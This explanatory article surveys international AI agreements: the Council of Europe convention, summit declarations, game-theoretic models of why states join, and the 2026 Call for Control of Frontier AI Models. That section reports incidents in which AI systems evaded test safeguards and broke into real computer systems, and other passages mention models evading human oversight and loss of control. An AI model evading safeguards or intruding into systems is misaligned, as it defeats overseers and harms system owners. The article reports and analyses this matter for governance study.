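# Regional and plurilateral AI agreements and the participation of states with leading AI developers

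## Regional and plurilateral agreements, and the states that host the leading AI developers

States make international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) in several forms, from joint statements to treaties, and only some are open to every country. A regional agreement has its core members in one part of the world. A plurilateral agreement joins a limited group of states from any region, by interest or invitation. Companies in the United States and China build most of the most capable AI models. These two countries are the chief host states, meaning states where the most capable developers are based. Because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, a regional or plurilateral agreement that lacks them may govern little of what its members intended it to cover.

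The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States but not China. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, and no other signatory had done so by late October 2026.

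If Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, which have all signed, ratified next, the convention would bind those four countries and, within the limits of the EU's powers, the EU's 27 member states. By the usual test, none of these 31 countries is home to a frontier developer. American and Chinese companies would have no new obligations at home, and the convention would affect them only where they did business in the 31 countries. In the 27 member states, the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it adopted separately in 2024.

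### Where the developers and the computing power are

Whether a state hosts a leading AI developer depends on how "leading" is defined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines it by training compute, the amount of processing used to train a model. The paper takes its threshold from Senate Bill 53, a 2025 Californian law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It counts a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if, according to published third-party estimates, no company headquartered there had trained such a model by 30 July 2026.

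France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but neither meets the threshold for a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues therefore count both countries as middle powers, meaning states that host no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives them some leverage over how others deploy models.

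The test is rough. It relies on outside estimates, and a company that trains efficiently may build a strong model with less compute. It also sorts countries into two groups without measuring differences within them, so it does not show how far apart the best American and the best Chinese models are.

Schwab and colleagues point out that training settles what a model can do, and that every product built on the model inherits those abilities. The developer's location matters because a government with authority over the developer can set conditions during training. Any other government must wait for the finished model and, in their words, "govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

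Their survey of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, suggests how much that position restricts lawmakers, or at least how cautious they have been. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas surveyed: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required any developer to have its model evaluated.

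The hardware is as concentrated as the companies. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe about 5 percent, according to a Deutsche Welle report cited in UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented*. That leaves China and all other countries with roughly 20 percent combined, so China's share cannot be much more than that. The figures are round and given without a method, so they are better read as orders of magnitude. Even so, they suggest that an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the world's computing capacity as well as the companies, while one without China would leave out much less capacity but still omit a second group of developers that could continue work the members had agreed to restrict.

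Several places that host no leading developer nonetheless hold a step in the making of AI chips that others find hard to replace:

- the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon;
- Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design;
- South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip;
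- Japan, a main supplier of the wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and production equipment that chip factories use.

Some proposals would have these suppliers use their position to pressure the host states. Taiwan is a special case in any such plan because most governments do not recognise it as a state and it can seldom join a treaty under its own name.

### How a state becomes bound

States first negotiate the text of an agreement, and taking part in the talks does not create any obligations for them. The Council of Europe's convention took roughly two years to negotiate, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026).

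The state may then sign. For most treaties, signature is a formal act of support, and the duties in the text apply only after ratification, when the signatory consents to be bound. To ratify, the state must follow the procedure set by its own law. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on why the convention has stalled, lists what this may involve: a vote in parliament, consultation between ministries, a check against existing law, and sometimes the drafting of new domestic rules. A government can sign quickly, but these steps can take years, and it may lose office before completing them.

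International organisations can also become parties where a treaty allows it, which affects how signatory states are counted. The Council of Europe says the 21 signatories of its AI treaty include all members of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. France, Germany and Italy are not listed separately in the treaty register, but are counted through the EU's signature.

A state that did not sign a treaty can join by accession, which replaces signature and ratification with a single step, on conditions that the treaty sets. According to LexBlog, any state in the world can apply to join the Council of Europe's convention, but accession requires unanimous approval. China could in principle apply, but a single refusal would block its accession.

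When a state joins a treaty, it may limit or choose among its duties through a reservation or declaration, if the treaty permits one. Ukraine has declared that the convention will not apply in territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control there. Norway used its declaration to take on more than the minimum. It will apply the main obligations directly to private actors, although the text would have let it choose other measures. Two parties to the same treaty can therefore have different duties, which can't be seen from a list of members.

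None of this has legal effect between the parties until the treaty enters into force, which happens when its own conditions are met. The Council of Europe's convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, the three months would end on 15 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

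A state that no longer wants to be bound by a treaty can withdraw from it. UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture* reports that Russia, which joined the European Convention for the Prevention of Torture in 1998, left it on 1 November 2026. The withdrawal ended the mandate of the treaty's committee to monitor places of detention on Russian territory, but this monitoring had already stopped working in practice because Russia refused to cooperate with the committee.

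Non-binding declarations skip most of these stages. A leader can endorse one without parliamentary approval. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September with names from 20 states and the European Commission, and remained open to others. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave the count as 21 countries one day later. The Council of Europe's convention took two years to reach a similar number of signatures, and none of those 20 states has yet ratified it. The leaders who endorsed the call took on no legal duty.

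### What a signature alone requires

Signing a treaty has legal effect even before ratification. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules on treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

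A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it need not pass a law, create a supervisor or report to anyone. It must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in advance, and how much that rules out depends on how specific the purpose is. If a treaty capped the compute used in training, for example, a signatory that rushed through a far larger training run before the cap took effect would arguably defeat the treaty's purpose, because the run could not be undone. The Council of Europe's convention has a broader aim, which Portfolio summarises as keeping AI from conflicting with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is hard to name an ordinary act of AI development that would defeat such a broad aim. The American signature of September 2024 therefore restrains American developers very little, and the United States could end even that restraint by announcing that it will not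 ratify.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. It still accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the AI convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but its working institutions do not yet exist, and for now its main effect is to signal a position. Signatories can claim credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty without immediately changing their domestic rules. On this account, a long list of signatures is weak evidence of how the signatories will act. Ratifications are stronger evidence, but there has been only one.

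### Regional, plurilateral, bilateral and universal arrangements

Diplomats often call any agreement among several states multilateral. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) takes the classic definition from the political scientist John Ruggie. That definition requires only that at least three states coordinate their relations under general principles of conduct. Other scholars reserve the word for inclusive and institutionalised dialogue, as distinct from small-group "minilateralism" and coalitions of the willing. Classifying agreements by who may join them is more useful for examining which host states take part.

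Universal arrangements, such as resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly, are open to all states. Bilateral arrangements have two parties, so one between the United States and China would include both states that host the leading AI developers and exclude all others. Regional arrangements include the EU's AI Act and the 2025 Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, is plurilateral.

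Some arrangements do not fit a single category. The Council of Europe is a regional body, but Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed its convention. The World AI Cooperation Organization is worldwide in name but plurilateral in its present membership; 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A state can also take part in more than one group. Kazakhstan is one of the organisation's founders, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and its president also endorsed the September call for control of frontier models.

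In the table, "in" means the state has signed or endorsed the text, or belongs to the body. Pax Silica is an American-led coalition on AI and chip supply chains, and REAIM is a series of summits on military AI.

| Arrangement | Binding or not | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | Non-binding | In | Out |
| REAIM call to action (2023) | Non-binding | In | In |
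| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | Non-binding | In | Out |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Non-binding | In | In |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI for sustainable development (2024) | Non-binding | In | In |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding | Out | Out |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Binding treaty, not in force | In (signed only) | Out |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement (February 2025) | Non-binding | Out | In |
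| Africa Declaration on AI (2025) | Non-binding | Out | Out |
| Pax Silica (2025) | Non-binding | In | Out |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Binding founding treaty | Out | In |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Non-binding | Out | Out |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (November 2026) | Non-binding | Out | Out |

Every text that includes both the United States and China, the states that host the leading AI developers, is non-binding. Of the three binding instruments, one includes China, the United States has signed but not ratified another, and the EU's includes neither state.

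The columns record governments, but companies sometimes act separately. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included three American ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The American Treasury Secretary attended the meeting, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports, but the United States did not sign. The three companies promised, among other things, to disclose their models' known risks and to set up ways to shut a model down. No Chinese company signed, and the declaration gives the nine governments no legal power to enforce an American developer's promise.

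## Why a host state joins or stays out

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), an economic study of climate treaties, explains that every international agreement is in effect voluntary, because states are legally equal and free to run their internal affairs. A state can bring a complaint to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the accused state to defend itself there or submit to a punishment, according to a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying in than by leaving.

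Voluntary agreements suffer from free riding, in which a state benefits from other states' restraint without doing its share. If each ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, Nordhaus estimates that $21 of the damage from an American ton falls outside the United States, so a government that counted only American losses would accept a carbon price of about $4. In a simple version of his model, countries acting separately would choose an average carbon price about 12 percent of the price that would be best for them jointly.

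A host state that limited its AI developers would itself bear the loss of profits and military uses, while other countries would share in any added safety.

### Why voluntary agreements stay small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that such agreements can improve little on separate action when many countries share the resource. The FAO chapter works through Barrett's model for pollution. Each country's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total reduction in pollution by all countries, q is the country's own reduction, w is the value of each unit of reduction to that country and c sets how fast its costs rise. A country acting alone cuts pollution until the next unit of reduction would cost it more than it gains. Members of an agreement count the benefit to all members, so each cuts more as the group grows.

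The chapter gives results for ten identical countries, with w = 10 and c = 0.25:

| Members | Net benefit per member | Net benefit per outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country gets 4,600 whether or not it joins a pair, so it loses nothing by joining. A fourth stays out because it would get 6,200 outside the group of three but only 5,600 as a member. The agreement therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation. Other assumptions about costs and benefits can produce larger agreements. But according to the chapter, when many countries share the problem, they sign in large numbers only if full cooperation would gain them very little over acting separately.

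Whether a state joins depends heavily on the number of countries involved, and few states host leading AI developers. With only two countries, both join. With the same values, each would get 600 by acting separately and 800 by cooperating. If one left and the other kept its promise, the one that left would get 1,000. Leaving is worse than staying only because the other country then reduces its own effort, which returns both to 600. The agreement holds as long as each can see what the other is doing and respond.

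This result is more hopeful for AI than the one for ten countries, but Barrett's model assumes that one country getting ahead leaves no other country worse off, which may not be true of AI.

### Penalties for staying out

Nordhaus asked whether a penalty on outsiders could overcome free riding. His model, C-DICE, divides the world into 15 regions, and each compares its income inside and outside a single climate agreement. Members must keep a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He ran 44 versions, combining four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with 11 tariff rates from zero to 10 percent. For each version, he searched for a coalition that no group of regions would want to join or leave.

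In one of his examples, every high-income country except the United States has joined an agreement with a carbon price of $25. If members charged outsiders no tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out, but with a 4 percent tariff it would be $44.1 billion better off. The tariff changes the result because the United States would lose $15.6 billion a year to the members' tariffs as an outsider, and as a member would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

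No region joined in any version without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent was enough for every region to join. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff, because the cost of joining rises with the carbon price while the loss from a given tariff does not. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, the United States joined in 70 percent and China in 63 percent.

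These results depend on outsiders accepting the tariffs without retaliating. Nordhaus assumes that governments would first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. He presents the work as an extended example and warns of the danger to the trading system. Barrett (2008) adds in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. Both doubts are serious for AI because a penalty would have to influence the world's two largest economies.

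Nordhaus explains that a trade penalty can work where other threats fail because a modest tariff can benefit the country that charges it, which makes the threat easier to believe. By contrast, a member that responds to free riding by abandoning its own restraint also harms itself. Refusing to sell AI chips lacks the tariff's advantage because the seller loses the sale.

### How much an agreement demands and how many join

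States can also attract more members to an agreement by asking less of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, questioned the view that states usually obey treaties without much enforcement. They accepted that compliance was high, but argued that this was because most treaties required only small changes from what members would have done anyway.

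They call the size of that change the depth of cooperation. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent and can punish cheating by suspending the agreement. A 5 percent cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Even if one violation ends the agreement permanently, the deepest cut the countries can sustain is about 37 percent. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so deeper agreements need harsher punishment.

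Downs and colleagues draw some of their evidence from arms control. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels but let both sides improve their weapons. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The later treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms made real cuts without provisions for punishment, which counts against their theory. They reply that the Soviet system was ending, so the earlier arms build-up is a poor guide to what would have happened without those treaties.

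If deep agreements need enforcement, their supporters may do better to admit only states that are likely to comply. This would create a trade-off between depth and breadth, in which larger groups accept weaker duties. Downs and colleagues answered "We do not know" to the question of whether states must choose between the two.

Gilligan (2004) argued that the trade-off need not arise if members can set their policies at different levels, because a reluctant state can then join without weakening the duties of the others. He noted that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, admitted very protectionist countries, including India in 1948, and that the founders of the International Monetary Fund also wanted wide membership. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce and Eldredge used statistical models of trade between pairs of countries and found that the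 GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, became less effective at promoting trade among members as more countries joined.

The order of admission may also matter. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that admitting members in sequence greatly eases the trade-off, and tests the claim on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

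For AI, the difficulty depends more on which states are members than on how many. An agreement between the United States and China alone could be narrow and deep. Middle powers could start a strict agreement among themselves, but its reach would depend on a host state joining later. A rule requiring developers only to publish safety policies they already publish might attract both host states but change almost nothing.

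### The joining condition, with an illustrative example

A simple condition brings these influences together. A host state joins if

R + A + P ≥ C

R is how much the host state reduces risk by joining. A is the value of benefits reserved for members, such as access to AI chips. P is the value of the penalties it avoids, such as trade restrictions on outsiders. C is what it gives up, including profits, military uses and some freedom to set its own policy. The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates of what a state would actually gain or lose from an AI treaty.

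| Situation | R | A | P | R + A + P | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state joins alone | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 | Stays out |
| The rival host state joins too | 8 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 10 | Joins |
| The state joins alone, with higher penalties | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | Just willing to join |

With the lower penalties, two host states in this position could wait for each other indefinitely, although both would prefer to join together. If other countries raised the penalty P from 3 to 6, one host state would be willing to join first.

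A promise to be bound only if both join would also work, without a higher penalty. Each state then compares 13 with 10, because it can no longer end up restrained while its rival is free. Treaty drafters can write this promise into the conditions for entry into force.

The promise also removes a chance to free ride. The value R = 8 assumes that the rival would not restrain itself if this state stayed out. If the rival had instead already bound itself unconditionally, and its restraint was worth 4 to this state whether or not the state joined, R would be only 4, the total would be 9, and the state would stay out. If the rival's duties lapse whenever this state is absent, the state loses the full 8 by staying out.

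### What differs for AI

The example keeps C at 10 whether or not the rival joins. That is reasonable for many environmental treaties, where a state that acts alone mainly loses money. With AI, a state that held back alone might also let its rival gain a decisive military lead. If that danger raised the cost of joining alone to 40, while the cost of joining together stayed at 10, A and P together would have to reach 38 before the state would join first. As the value of a lead rises, the members can achieve less by rewarding or penalising one host state, and they have a greater need for both host states to join at once.

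A lead in AI might not be decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive lead would require a sudden leap in military capability and a way to defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up through their own projects or interfere before the leader was too far ahead.

Restraint in AI is also hard to verify, which makes R uncertain. Suppose the rival has signed but may secretly continue, in which case R is 2 instead of 8. With A = 2, P = 3 and C = 10, joining is worthwhile only if the state believes there is at least a 50 percent chance that its rival will comply. The threshold would be higher if secret cheating could also give the rival a decisive lead.

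Inspection can raise that trust, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work and expect controls on AI as a whole to fail, since armies and civilian companies use much the same general AI technology. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, because building it would require very large data centres that other states could observe. They acknowledge that such a project could become harder to observe if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

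Governments also disagree about the size of the risk. Each state acts on its own estimate of R, so a treaty that seems worthwhile to one may not seem worthwhile to another. If one host state thought the danger was half as large as the other did, its R for joint membership would be 4 and its total 9, so it would stay out even if it fully trusted its rival.

Free riding may be less attractive with an AI agreement than with a climate agreement. Every ton of emissions avoided helps somewhat, whoever avoids it, so a state that stays out of a climate agreement still benefits from other states' cuts. If a single uncontrolled AI system could harm everyone, a state that stayed out of an AI agreement and kept racing would expose itself to much of the danger that other states were trying to avoid, so it would gain less from their restraint.

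### Whether racing is rational

The case for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, so a government that holds back risks its independence if its rival continues. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024 and compared the likely advantage to that of nuclear weapons. The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

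Katzke and Futerman accept the premise that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes racing self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat great powers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and racing to finish first would leave them less time for safety work. Even if they kept control, the system could give a few officials or executives enough power to overthrow democratic government at home.

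They conclude that the two host states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other chose. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. Their table can be read more than one way, but on the reading that fits their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will too. This supports their view that verification need not be close to perfect.

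That low threshold depends on the payoff for being left behind. In the table, this payoff is only one point worse than that of a mutual race, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the winner gains complete military dominance. If it were −50 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the threshold would rise to about 86 percent. A state might then prefer mutual restraint but still race because it could not be sure its rival would hold back.

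In another example, an American government about to build superintelligence puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. A government concerned above all with national survival would go ahead, despite a 10 percent risk to humanity. An agreement would make restraint the better choice only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

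The type of dilemma also determines how much punishment a treaty needs. In a trust dilemma, a state that knows its rival is complying has no reason to cheat, so Katzke and Futerman expect that fear of war could be enough to enforce an agreement. They also doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's choice when its survival is at stake. If a state expects to control superintelligence and values dominance more than mutual restraint, it has a reason to cheat even when its rival complies. The warning by Downs and colleagues about deep agreements then applies, and visible compliance by one side would give the other an opportunity to cheat.

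Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also reject a race. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. They argue that a successful American project would have to keep its lead, avoid war, keep its systems under control and then turn its technical advantage into a lasting strategic one, without allowing a seizure of power at home. They also describe how countries might slow one another's projects by threatening sabotage. Such threats would penalise racing even without a treaty, but only while each side could see and reach the other's projects. The threats might also lead to escalation.

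Much of the argument depends on their estimate of the danger, which a government need not accept if it thinks the systems can be controlled. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest when both host states fear superintelligence, know that the other does too, and can check what the other is building. Barnett and Scher propose a step that would require less agreement at the start, in which states would build the means to monitor advanced AI development and stop it if necessary, while leaving open whether they would ever order a halt. A host state would give up less by joining, since it would not have to stop its developers immediately, but it would still have to let others see enough of its computing facilities to make a later halt possible.

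## Non-binding declarations and who signs them

A declaration is the easiest kind of agreement for a host state to join, because it needs no ratification and no court or committee can penalise a government that ignores it. The cost C in the joining condition R + A + P ≥ C therefore falls close to zero. R, the reduction in risk, usually falls too, because a state that promises little gives its rival little reason to change course. A government may still sign for a small diplomatic benefit, such as good relations with the country that wrote the text.

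At most summits the organising government circulates a draft, and delegations negotiate until those who intend to sign can accept every line. If an important state opposes a clause, the drafters usually make it vaguer or delete it. Natorski finds the same three ideas across AI texts from many international bodies: that AI opens a new era, that its spread is inevitable, and that it brings both opportunities and risks. Including both opportunities and risks helps drafters because governments that mainly want growth and those that mainly fear accidents can sign the same text.

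The sponsors of some declarations skip this negotiation, settle the wording among themselves and then invite others to endorse it. They can ask for more because they do not need the host states' consent. However, the host states face no penalty for staying out, and their absence does not block the declaration.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Natorski compares this warning with the declaration's equally strong praise for AI's potential. The signatories agreed to study the risks together, develop national policies in response and meet again, but no government accepted a limit on its developers.

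The United States and China could both sign without changing their policies. Two days earlier, President Biden had issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, a stronger requirement than anything in the declaration. China had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size.

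The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced several texts with different signatories. Leaders from the EU and ten countries, including the United States, adopted the Seoul Declaration, which called for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Ministers from the EU and 27 countries, again including the United States, then signed a more specific statement. They promised to work towards shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, for example if it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign, and its reasons remain unclear.

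Sixteen companies made separate commitments at Seoul. They promised to publish their own risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. One of them, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thus committed to more in writing than its government did.

The organisers of France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 gave less attention to extreme risks. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement in favour of open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI. The United States, now under President Trump, refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and he objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. Britain also refused, for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity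 on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration on wider access to AI, skills, energy efficiency, economic growth and trustworthy systems. Its projects were voluntary. The United States and China both signed, although Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was compatible with that position because the declaration created no rules and no supervisory body. The declaration also suited India, which has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities between countries, according to the Indian opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (The Tribune, 2026).

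### Military declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action, a general appeal for responsible use. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action, which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a text on chains of command, testing and training, but the United States and China did not.

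In February 2023 the United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it pledge to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The number of endorsers grew from 47 to 58 by the end of 2024, but China, whose armed forces American planners worry about most, never joined. The United States gave up little, since it had drawn much of the text from existing Pentagon policy.

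### The network of AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. At the Seoul leaders' session, the ten participating countries and the EU agreed to connect these institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

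The network does technical work. Members compare their methods for testing models and run joint exercises, in which several institutes test the same model to see whether they get the same result. No member needs to change its law to take part.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, after the Trump administration decided to move away from the word "safety". In December 2025 the network also dropped the word and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States remained a member, so the administration was apparently still willing to cooperate on measurement. This cooperation also helps American companies because it makes other countries more likely to accept the same tests.

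### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call at the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026. It followed several incidents in which AI systems had evaded the safeguards of their tests and broken into real computer systems. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland contains three demands:

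- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
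- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first 22 signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain why some reports counted 21 countries.

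Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his support came from the view that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He added that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Tribune also lists India, Japan and South Korea as non-signatories. The Netherlands was therefore the only main chip-supply country to sign, so the call did not bring together the countries that could put the most pressure on the states that host leading AI developers.

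The demands are more specific than those of the earlier summits, but they leave the difficult decisions for later. Hindustan Times notes that the call does not set thresholds for international action or create an agency or a testing regime. The first demand is for mandatory testing, but testing is mandatory only if some government requires it, and the two governments with direct authority over most frontier developers did not sign.

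The published text gives no reason for the host states' absence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. That position conflicts directly with the proposal for an international institution.

China's absence is harder to reconcile with its stated position. Six days before the launch, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance and wanted a global framework based on broad consensus, Xinhua reported. The call's third demand is close to that position. China may have objected more strongly to the call's demand for outside evaluators with access to companies' models, or it may have been reluctant to endorse a text written mainly by European governments. Guo was not commenting on the call,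 so his remarks don't show whether either explanation is correct.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

While other governments were gathering endorsements in New York, the United States and China were negotiating with each other. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng spent about eight hours in New York discussing several subjects, including a way to notify each other of AI incidents. Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced both a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents.

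ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements of this outcome, which are worded almost identically. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI in general, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent said later talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

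These plans ask each government to share information but leave it free to develop whatever it likes. They could still be useful. If an AI agent that nobody had authorised attacked a Chinese power grid from an American data centre, an early warning from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But the two sides would have to agree beforehand on when to send a warning. The article in The Tribune compares the channel with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident was. The United States and China have published no shared definition of an AI incident. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that an endorsement by the two leaders creates "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and act on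 what they learn.

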